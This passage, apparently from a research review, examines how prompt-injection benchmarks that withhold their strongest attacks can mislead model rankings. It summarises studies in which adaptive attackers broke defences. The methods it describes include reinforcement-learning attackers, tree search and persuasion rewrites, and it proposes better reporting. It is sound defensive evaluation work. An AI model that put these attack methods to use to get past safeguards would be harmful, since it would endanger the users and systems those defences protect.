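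Even the best models score quite differently at different query budgets. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the maximum budget. A ranking based on one run per public attack uses the smallest possible budget, so it may not hold for an attacker with hundreds of attempts.

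### What b3's own checks show

Bazinska and colleagues tested how much b3's ranking depends on their choice of attacks. They compared the original ranking with each alternative using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

Excluding each model's results on attacks that players had found against that same model didn't change the models' ranking at all. The ranking also stayed much the same when each model was scored only on the best attack for each application and defence level, instead of on the average over all attacks. The second result is reassuring for anyone who cares about the worst case, but both scoring methods used the strong private attacks.

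The most relevant check is the "low quality" variant, which drops every attack that scored above 0.75 on any reference model. The appendix shows its correlation only in a chart, and the text's comment that "most of the ranking is preserved" covers this variant and three others together.

Bazinska and colleagues also measured how two larger changes affected the ranking. They wrote ten new scenarios with similar attack routes but different goals and used an LLM to adapt the attacks to them. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. They then had the LLM adapt the attacks back to the original scenarios, and the correlation fell to 0.57, even though only the attacks had changed, mostly for the worse. They conclude that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of scenarios does.

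This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. According to the paper, a correlation of 0.75 is higher than about 97% of random rankings would produce, and 0.57 is higher than about 90%. Those percentages are right for a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, 0.57 would be higher than more than 99.9% of random rankings would produce, so the researchers probably ran these checks on the seven reference models, not all 34. With only seven, the difference between 0.57 and 0.75 could easily be chance.

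A correlation of 0.57 also allows some large changes in the ranking. With seven models, swapping the first with the third, the second with the fourth, and the fifth with the seventh gives this correlation. A company that chose the top model on the weaker attacks would get the third-best model.

The low-quality check applies to b3's public set only if Lakera used the same rule for its release, which is likely but unconfirmed. If Lakera did, the check is direct evidence that the public attacks mostly preserve the order of the models it covered. It would not show how a new model compares with them. The rule limits scores only on the reference models, so a new model could rank below an equally vulnerable reference model. If Lakera removed more attacks than the rule requires, the public set is weaker than the variant and the order may be less reliable.

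Bazinska and colleagues found that the best and worst models were fairly consistent across the three defence levels but not across task types, such as extracting confidential text or triggering a tool. A filter that removed mostly one type of attack would therefore change the ranking. The size of the public set suggests that it has an equal number of attacks per application, which would avoid this problem, but it could still lack whole techniques within an application.

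Anyone could settle much of this without access to the private attacks by running the paper's 34 models on the public set and comparing their ranking with the published one. The Inspect Evals page for b3 lists no such results. Testing all 34 would be expensive, but a test on ten models with widely spread scores would be more informative than a correlation based on seven.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena

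The Arena is another test, because Dziemian and colleagues ranked the same models in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model per attempt in the competition (8.5%), but on the private benchmark its rate (45%) was lower than those of Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

A gap of eight points over 2,679 attacks is unlikely to be due to chance, even though copied templates make the effective number smaller. The mix of scenarios may explain part of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a graphical interface and 8.9% where it used ordinary tools. The benchmark's cap on attacks per model and scenario limited how much any one weakness could count. But Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked as the most vulnerable model in the competition even without the graphical scenarios. The two rates also differ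 in that the first depends on how easily participants found new attacks against a model, and the second on how well it resisted attacks that had already worked on some model.

The ranking was more stable among the most robust models. The Claude models came first by both measures, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. A different selection of attacks changed the order among the weakest models but preserved the broad groups. The 95 public attacks don't preserve even these groups, because the filter used to select them puts Gemini 2.5 Pro near zero alongside Claude Opus 4.5.

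The choice of attacks can also make the most robust model rank below a less robust one. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked again on it at least half the time, but on one other model only 44% of the time. On those attacks alone, Opus 4.5 would not have ranked first. With so few attacks this may be noise, but a model will generally look worse on attacks that people developed against it.

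Rankings can differ between benchmarks even when both use strong attacks. In the Arena, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) than against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). In b3, Haiku 4.5 was more secure than Sonnet 4.5, with or without reasoning enabled. The benchmarks use different scenarios and define success differently, so both results could be right.

### Two defences that changed places

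*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) provides the clearest reversal. It compares two ways of training a model to respond to a prompt containing an injection as if the injection weren't there. One method, BCT, trains the model to reproduce the answer it gave to the clean prompt. The other, ACT, trains it to match the internal activations it had on the clean prompt just before it started its response. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts.

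On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the order depended on the test.

| ASR on GPT-OSS-20B | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection templates | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| Attacker trained against the defended model | 57.4% | 37.0% |

Someone who had only the fixed templates would have ranked BCT well ahead of ACT. Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the adaptive attacker, separately for each defended model, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models. The two rows come from different sets of tasks, so the attacker's ability to adapt may not explain the whole reversal. However, BCT also generally did better than ACT on the study's fixed attacks for this model, with the widest gap on the templates in the table.

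The study also includes a case of the floor problem. On Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, both methods brought the fixed attacks' success rate close to zero, so they looked equally good. The adaptive attacker succeeded less often against ACT than against BCT on all three. On Gemma, neither method held up well against the adaptive attacker, although both had looked strong against the fixed attacks. On the fifth model, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT did better against the adaptive attacker but made the model worse at ordinary tasks, so ACT isn't simply the better method.

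*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50% against other defences that had low rates on fixed attacks. The ranking would stay the same if the rate rose equally for every defence, but the results for GPT-OSS-20B show that the increases can differ enough to reverse it.

### When to trust the order

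A ranking on public attacks deserves some trust if the models' scores are well above zero and far enough apart. For two models tested once on the same attacks, the tester can count the attacks that broke only one of them. If the models are equally robust, each such attack is equally likely to have broken either one. Six such attacks would then all break the same model about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. So if none of the 95 public attacks broke one model, at least six must have broken the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Near-copies of one template should count as a single attack, which makes the requirement stricter.

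The ranking of models should also hold within each kind of attack in the public set. If one model does better against every technique and in every application, robustness is more likely to fall on a single scale, and the withheld attacks are more likely to produce the same ranking. If the ranking differs between techniques, the overall ranking depends on the mix of attacks, which the filter may have changed. This check can't cover a technique that the makers withheld entirely.

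A fair comparison also depends on each model's history with the attacks. The comparison is unfair if the filter used only one of the two models, or a close relative of it, as a reference model. It is also unfair if one developer trained on the public attacks or had access to the withheld ones, as several developers did after the Arena. This condition is the hardest of those listed here for an outsider to verify, because developers rarely disclose which attacks they trained on.

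Finally, every model needs the same judge, the same number of attempts and an attacker of the same skill. This requirement still applies when the attacks are stronger. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks but warn against ranking the defences by these results, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

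## Security scores that fell under stronger and adaptive attacks

Researchers have repeatedly retested defences and models that did well against fixed attacks, and most of the scores got much worse. A retest can change the strength of the attacks, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker adapts to the target. Withholding a benchmark's best attacks changes only the strength, so we need to know what changed in each retest before using it as evidence about such benchmarks.

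### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defences, work they later presented at USENIX Security 2026. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have an attack success rate near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work, and against most of the 12 it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

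Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks or use a separate detector to screen its inputs or outputs. Two run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

| Type of defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Added wording | RPO 98%, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95% |
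| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel 100% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. These figures come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich. It gives an agent simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and hides injected instructions in some of the data the agent reads.

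The automated attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, testing how well it works and revising the best attempts. In one version, a language model learns which attacks succeed through reinforcement learning. It had the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and it made 32 series of five attempts for each case. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of scenarios attacked by both the search program and the participants, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

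The adaptive attacks were stronger than those in the original tests, more numerous, and tailored to each defence. The success rates were also measured differently, since a fixed test typically tries an attack once per case, while the adaptive rate is roughly the share of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. Repeated attempts alone could therefore, in principle, explain much of a rise from 1% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues didn't try to separate these causes, because they only wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence. They did check the successful attacks by hand, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the high rates.

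Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences that leading conferences had accepted. The 2018 paper showed that some defences merely obscured the gradients that automated attacks follow, the weakness Goodfellow pointed out in CLEVER. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on attacks made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks throughout, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. They think LLM defences are tested less well now than image classifiers were ten years ago, because researchers reuse lists of old attacks or run a generic attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

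### Stronger attacks that stayed private

A test from January 2025 more closely resembles a filtered benchmark. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), describes experiments on AgentDojo with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

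AgentDojo allows one attempt per case, so repeated attempts did not cause the increase. The red teamers adapted their attacks to the model while writing them, but the final test used fixed attacks on new tasks. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, although nobody had designed them for those environments.

CAISI published its improved version of AgentDojo, but apparently not the new attacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the official data record, lists bug fixes, new attacker goals, a new terminal environment and a connection to the Inspect testing software, but doesn't mention any attacks. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to a public version of the benchmark, confirms that the better attacks "are not publicly available". Unlike the guides to b3, it at least discloses that stronger attacks exist.

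The public version includes only one attack, a message that claims to override earlier instructions. In June 2025, it succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers can't tell from that figure whether the private attacks would have succeeded 10% or 80% of the time. A tester with only the public attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate against the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 70 percentage points.

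CAISI also measured the effect of repetition alone by running each attack 25 times for five attacker goals, such as sending a login code to a stranger or running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. It would have been close to 100% if the attempts had been independent, so the successes were clustered here too.

### More attempts and feedback

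*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used language models as attackers in 21 scenarios, such as getting a reviewer to accept a paper or a coding assistant to reveal a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, so it could learn from each failure. The defender started every round with no memory of the previous ones.

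| Defender | ASR in the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each percentage is based on 315 contests, so the 1.0% represents only three successes. A tester who stopped after the first round would have found almost no weakness in any of the models and almost no difference between them. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures probably understate how often an attacker would succeed with more rounds.

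The table combines the effect of more attempts with the effect of feedback. To separate them, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in three of the scenarios, with 15 attempts for every attacker. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of the 36 when they couldn't. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had actually repaired, but the difference between 11 and zero is still too large to attribute to chance. More attempts helped little in this experiment unless the attacker could learn from them, although zero out of 36 is compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%.

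The attacker's skill also matters. Across all three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as an attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported an adaptive ASR about a third as high as one who tested with Opus. Like a list of attacks, an adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

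### Attackers trained against one defence

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks with nearly the same number of attempts. They applied three defences to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and tested them on SEP, a benchmark that puts an extra, usually harmless request in the text a model has to process. In the fixed test, they tried six standard injections on each example. For the adaptive test, they used PISmith, the self-improving attack program that never got started in the *RAISED* tests, to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker then wrote ten injections for each of 1,024 new examples. Both tests counted a success if any injection for an example worked.

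| ASR on SEP | Six fixed attacks | Ten attacks by a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

If the attacks were equally strong and independent, ten attempts instead of six would have raised Meta-SecAlign's rate from 28.9% to about 43%. The other 51 points of the increase must come from attacks that worked better against this defence.

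SecOPD, the defence that Peng and colleagues developed, held up much better. It trains the model to answer as its original version would have without the injection, and it gives feedback on each piece of the answer separately, whereas the GRPO defence gives one reward for the whole answer. Peng and colleagues found that the trained attacker raised the attack success rate against SecOPD from 1.3% to 9.0%. If it had multiplied the odds of success by about 39, as it did with Meta-SecAlign, the rate would have reached about 34%. The fixed attacks ranked the three defences correctly, unlike the fixed templates in the comparison of BCT and ACT on GPT-OSS-20B.

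An adaptive attack can still be weak. Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler method that only adjusted a standard injection to the model's message format. It succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, less often than the six fixed attacks combined. Someone who tested only this method could have reported that Meta-SecAlign resisted 94.5% of adaptive attacks, even though a trained attacker succeeded on 94.0% of examples.

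SecOPD's 9.0% could also rise under stronger attacks. Its developers tested it themselves, and their trained attacker was a small 4-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that future attacks may break the defence. On AgentDojo they used only the public override message, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD, 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign and 0.7% against the GRPO defence. These low figures don't show how any of the three would fare against an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

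*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested seven defences on AgentDojo with several fixed attacks and six kinds of adaptive attacker. For each defence, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign were among the defences whose low attack success rates under fixed attacks rose to as much as 50% under adaptive ones.

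However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because running the adaptive attacks on all 420 would have cost too much. The researchers chose 40 cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable to at least one fixed attack. This choice can raise the ASR even if the attacks stay the same. Suppose the undefended model is vulnerable in 40% of cases, and a defence has an ASR of 10%, with all the successful attacks in those vulnerable cases. Testing only those cases would raise the ASR to 25%. The choice of cases therefore probably explains some of the increase in the study, and running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much. With so few cases, a rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

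The same study presents its own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Its average ASR over the six adaptive attackers was 2.9% on one model and 3.75% on the other, or seven and nine successes in 240 runs. This is a good result, especially on cases chosen for their vulnerability. But an attacker could try all six methods on each case. If the successes all fell on different cases, that attacker would have succeeded in 18% of cases on the first model and 23% on the second.

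### Fixed disguises and tree search on Claude models

Most of the defences above are research prototypes, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports figures for commercial models. This is the red-team study that found Claude Fable 5.1 less robust than Fable 5. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

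The fixed attacks disguised each request in one of six ways, such as encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play template. They succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts against Fable 5 (0.04%) and 80 of 46,956 against Opus 4.8 (0.17%). The main adaptive attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weakest and develops the rest. It succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of those to Opus 4.8.

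These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the study counts each disguise as a separate attempt but a whole tree search as one. If each success with a fixed disguise was on a different request, the six disguises together succeeded on 0.2% of requests to Fable 5 and 1.0% to Opus 4.8. Even then, the tree search succeeded on 23 times as many requests to Fable 5 and eight times as many to Opus 4.8.

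Feedback may explain less of this than one would expect from an attack called "adaptive". About half of the search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, before the attacker had learned much from the model's replies. One-shot persuasion, which rewrites each request once without feedback, did almost as well against Fable 5.1 (7.6%) as the tree search (8.8%). A stored collection of persuasive rewrites would therefore have given almost the same result as an adaptive search for Fable 5.1, but a badly misleading one for Fable 5, against which persuasion hardly ever worked.

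The results for Fable 5.1 also show how withholding strong attacks could hide a weakness. Persuasive rewrites worked about as well as tree search against this model. If a benchmark's makers withheld those rewrites because they worked well on their reference models, and published only the disguises, the public set would contain nothing like them. An outsider would need to get the withheld attacks or think of persuasion independently to find the weakness.

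### How much of the gap comes from withholding

No study here compares a benchmark's public attacks with its withheld ones while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | ASR | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign | 2% to 96% | New attacks, more attempts, adaptation to the defence |
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% to 81% | New attacks written for the model |
| CAISI, five attacker goals | 57% to 80% | 25 attempts instead of one |
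| Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 7.9% | 15 attempts instead of one, with feedback |
| Jain and colleagues, three scenarios | 0% to 36% | Feedback only |
| Peng and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% to 94.0% | Attacker trained against the defence, ten attacks instead of six |
| Franco, Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% to 5.0% | New attacks, more attempts per request, feedback |

CAISI's increase from 11% to 81% comes closest to showing the effect of withholding attacks, because the public has the weaker attacks but not the stronger ones. However, the red teamers wrote the stronger attacks for the same model they tested. b3 and the Arena collected their attacks on a range of models, and an outsider will often want to test a model that is not among them. b3's gap between 0.18 and 0.56 comes from comparing stored attacks within a single collection, but selecting the best 210 attacks inflates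 the gap by an unknown amount.

Jain and colleagues tested whether stored adaptive attacks still work when reused. They replayed the attack sequences from 62 successful contests, running each one three times against each of the three defenders. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% against the other two. A withheld set could therefore be much less effective against a new model than the adaptive tests suggest, and publishing it would reveal only part of that model's weakness.

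Although the average was 12%, transfer depended heavily on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while sequences that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists the same asymmetry in the Arena data among its main findings. Withholding therefore probably distorts a model's score most when the withheld attacks have beaten models at least as robust as the one under test. If they have beaten only weaker models, a strong new model might resist most of them anyway, and its main risk would be attacks nobody has collected yet.

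In another respect, the studies may understate the problem. Most of their fixed tests used well-known attacks without first removing the strongest ones, whereas a filtered public set contains only the weaker attacks. Suppose a model has an ASR of 2% on a public set, 30% on the best withheld attack and 90% against an adaptive attacker. Publishing the withheld set would close 28 points of the 88-point gap between the public set and the adaptive attacker. The other 60 points would remain with any fixed list, filtered or not.

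No single ratio between fixed and adaptive scores holds across the studies, so a developer can't estimate an adaptive score by multiplying a public one. A fixed or first-round ASR of 2% or less rose to 5.0% for Fable 5, 7.9% for Opus 4.6, 9.0% for SecOPD and 96% for Meta-SecAlign. The tests differ in their tasks and attackers, so the results can't be used to rank the four systems, but they show that an ASR near zero is compatible with almost any result under stronger attack.

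The published cases are also not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences, and successful attacks attract more attention than failed ones. The two defences that held up best here, SecOPD and RETA, have so far faced mainly attacks run by their own developers. We therefore can't estimate from these studies how often a low fixed score is misleading.

### Whether adaptive attackers are realistic

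Developers may argue that hardly any real attacker is as well informed or as persistent as the ones in these tests. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of the defence, and their search program had access to a detector's confidence that each attempt was an attack. Participants in their competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually sees none of this, and a company can block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages.

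In three of the scenarios from Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender forgot each attempt, but in 31% when it remembered earlier ones. When the researchers also told the attacker to use the continuing conversation, the rate fell to 15%. Their main results assume a defender without memory, which fits an attacker who can open a new session for every attempt. A service that recognises returning attackers could stop more attacks.

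Nasr and colleagues reply that a security test should assume the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Otherwise, the system may pass only because the attacker doesn't know the details, which someone could leak or publish. They also don't expect a defence to withstand unlimited computing power. Encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but a defence that falls after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no comparable protection.

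MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the check secret would have reduced the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence would still have failed against 76% of attacks.

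These attacks can also take little effort. Peng and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from a different dataset. In the final test, it received no feedback and had ten attempts per example. A criminal could similarly practise on a private copy of an open-weight model, or through an ordinary account with a commercial service, then plant the finished attack where the real target will read it. This weakens the argument that attackers can't see how their target responds. Franco's attacker was an open-weight model that ran on local hardware without a human expert. CAISI notes that members of the public found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models in the Arena.

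The objection is still right that an adaptive ASR doesn't predict what share of real attacks will succeed, because many real attackers copy old prompts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against these attackers, even though every detector they tested failed against a determined one. A company that mainly worries about crude attacks may learn more from a good collection of known attacks, provided it reports the attackers' effort alongside the score. A filtered public set is a poor substitute, because people who copy attacks will choose the most effective ones they can find, including any that resemble the withheld set.

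## Keeping attacks private and still reporting a usable estimate

Publishing every attack, instead of a filtered set, lets outsiders measure the average and the best attack directly, but the results are accurate only for models that finished training before the release. Developers of later models can train on the attacks, deliberately or because a web crawler collected them, and their models' scores improve even if the models are no harder to attack in general.

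Models do memorise published answers. In November 2026, the software-security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company had to discard 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data. Evaluators can sometimes detect memorised code because it matches the original. Memorised attacks are harder to detect because a model that has memorised an attack refuses it, as a robust model would.

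A full release would also give real attackers working attacks, such as the 44 Arena attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 and most other models. A private set of strong attacks avoids both problems and can measure robustness better than any public set, if someone runs it on new models and reports the results. Benchmark makers who can't arrange this can still release information about the attacks they withheld.

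### Describing the withheld attacks

The easiest remedy is to publish the filter rule, the number of attacks withheld and the distribution of their scores. The number alone turns truncated data into censored data, which narrowed the estimate considerably in the earlier exponential example. The distribution lets readers use a measurement of the missing tail instead of an assumption about it.

Disclosing the success rates of the ten attacks withheld from the earlier pool of 10,000 would let an outsider know that the best attack works 60% of the time. Without those rates, the outsider knows only that its success rate is between 2% and 100%.

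The makers should rerun the withheld attacks before publishing their scores, because attacks chosen for high scores got those scores partly by luck. They should also break the figures down by application and technique, and say how many attacks are near-copies of one template. The Arena's 63 simulation attacks would then appear as a single method that worked in 21 scenarios. This breakdown shows attackers which techniques are worth trying, so makers worried about that can give the number of techniques without naming them.

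Gray Swan already discloses most of this for the Arena. For b3, Lakera would need to add a sentence or two to the dataset's documentation giving the cutoff and the number of attacks above it.

This remedy is limited because all the disclosed scores come from the reference models. An attack that works 60% of the time on those models might work 5% or 95% of the time on a new one, and readers can't tell which from a description of the attack's past results.

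Makers could solve that problem by releasing a random sample of the strong attacks. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks succeed 60% of the time and the rest 2%. The makers publish all 9,000 weak attacks and a random 100 of the strong ones. An outsider who counts each strong attack ten times will get

(9,000 × 2% + 10 × 100 × 60%) / 10,000 = 7.8%,

which is the mean of the full pool. The same weighting gives an unbiased estimate for any new model, as long as its developer hasn't trained on the sample. But an attacker needs only one of those 100 attacks, so random release makes sense only where the risk of misuse is low. Bazinska and colleagues think it is fairly low for b3, whose attacks are tailored to its own applications.

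### Converting scores through reference models

The benchmark's makers can also run several models on both the weak public attacks and the strong private ones, and publish both scores for each model. Other people can then use these pairs to estimate another model's score on the strong attacks from its score on the weak ones.

| Model | ASR on the public set | ASR on the withheld set |
|---|---|---|
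| Reference model 1 | 2% | 17% |
| Reference model 2 | 5% | 34% |
| Reference model 3 | 10% | 53% |
| Reference model 4 | 20% | 71% |
| New model | 8% | 47% (estimate) |

For all four models, the odds of success are about ten times as high on the withheld set as on the public set. No single multiplier fits the success rates themselves, because the withheld rate is more than eight times the public rate for the first model and less than four times for the last. The new model's public rate of 8% means odds of 8 to 92. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 80 to 92, or an estimated withheld rate of 47%. To show how far to trust the conversion, the makers can leave out each reference model in turn, predict its withheld score from the others and publish the average error.

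Suppose the developer trains the new model on the public attacks. Its public rate falls from 8% to 1%, but the training hardly helps against other attacks, so the withheld rate falls only from 47% to 45%. The conversion turns 1% into an estimate of 9%, a fifth of the true figure. The estimate is wrong because the reference models had no training on the public attacks, so the relationship between their public and withheld rates doesn't hold for the new model.

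The makers can guard against this by keeping a random half of the weak attacks private as a control. A model that wasn't trained on any of them should score about the same on both halves. If each half has 500 attacks, a model that has memorised the published ones might fail on five of those and 40 of the private ones. The control won't detect training that makes a model resist weak techniques in general but not strong ones. In that case, scores on both halves improve together and the conversion is still wrong.

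Scores near zero convert to imprecise estimates even without any training. If none of 95 public attacks succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, which in this example converts to 24%. The developer would learn only that the rate on the strong attacks is probably between zero and 24%.

No conversion formula can work for the Arena's public set, because it would have to turn the same score of about zero into 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The b3 benchmark is a better candidate because its public attacks still score 0.18 on average. Lakera has already published scores on the private attacks for 34 models and would only have to add a column for the public attacks.

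### Running the private set for others

Measuring a model's score on the private attacks is more accurate than estimating it. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from a month-long public competition against agents based on 22 models. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, caused a policy violation. The researchers selected high-impact attacks from these for the benchmark, which has a private leaderboard where outsiders see the scores but not the attacks.

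When Zou, Lin and colleagues ran ART on 19 models, nearly all the models violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 queries. The published abstract gives a success rate near 100% for every agent. This is strong evidence that all the agents were vulnerable. But when attacks are so strong that every model fails, the benchmark can't rank the models, so a report based on a very strong private set also needs to include results for one or a few attempts.

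Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the Arena's full benchmark on request. They have also released the scenarios and scoring code without the private attacks, so researchers who can write strong attacks of their own don't have to depend on Gray Swan's.

Gray Swan's later *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 78 models, using attacks from 19 competitions. The company keeps the test items private "so they stay out of training data" and promises to publish every result. Without that promise, a developer who commissions a private test could keep quiet about a bad score.

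Private testing requires trust in whoever runs it. Gray Swan runs competitions sponsored by some of the developers whose models it compares, which is at least a potential conflict of interest. The company can also make mistakes that outsiders cannot find. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in some of Gray Swan's earlier tests, runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning mode because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan found the error itself, and the card gives corrected results.

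Even a developer may not know exactly how the evaluator tested competing models. Anthropic writes that it is "our understanding" that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The Claude models ran without their protections against prompt injection, so the comparison could be unfair to Anthropic.

Independent checks are possible without publishing the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI have the full Arena data and could rerun a random sample to confirm the scores. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its attack list that changes if anyone edits the list. If the evaluator later releases the attacks, anyone can verify that the list is the original one.

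Using private attacks can also expose them. To test a closed model, the evaluator usually has to send every attack to the developer's servers, where the developer could log it. A contract can forbid training on the logs, but outsiders can't easily check compliance. Access may also be unequal, since a large developer can arrange a test before release, while a small company or a university group may have to wait its turn or pay. Someone also has to pay for the runs, and Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1 took more than 7,000 of them.

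Scores on the private set also depend on which models the participants attacked when they created it. Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse because people tailored the attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but every published score then reflects attacks developed against some other model. A competition aimed at Fable 5.1 itself would probably find attacks that work better on it. In the Arena, the attacks found against Opus 4.5 worked at least half the time when retried on that model, compared with 2.5% for the whole collection.

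### New competitions and delayed release

Regular competitions supply new attacks to replace those that developers have seen or patched. By September 2026, Gray Swan's private benchmark had 1,804 attacks selected from its competitions because they transferred well between models. Anthropic could add 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios to its results for Fable 5.1. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 for the Arena competition.

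New attacks make scores harder to compare over time. If the best model's ASR falls from 5% to 1% between two rounds, the models may have improved or the new attacks may be weaker. Larger prizes push ASR up by attracting more skill and effort. Exam boards handle a similar problem by repeating some questions from year to year. Benchmark makers could likewise keep a fixed sample of old attacks and a few old models in every round. Anthropic's policy of leaving out models that participants have attacked makes it harder to keep old models, since it has removed some of them from its charts.

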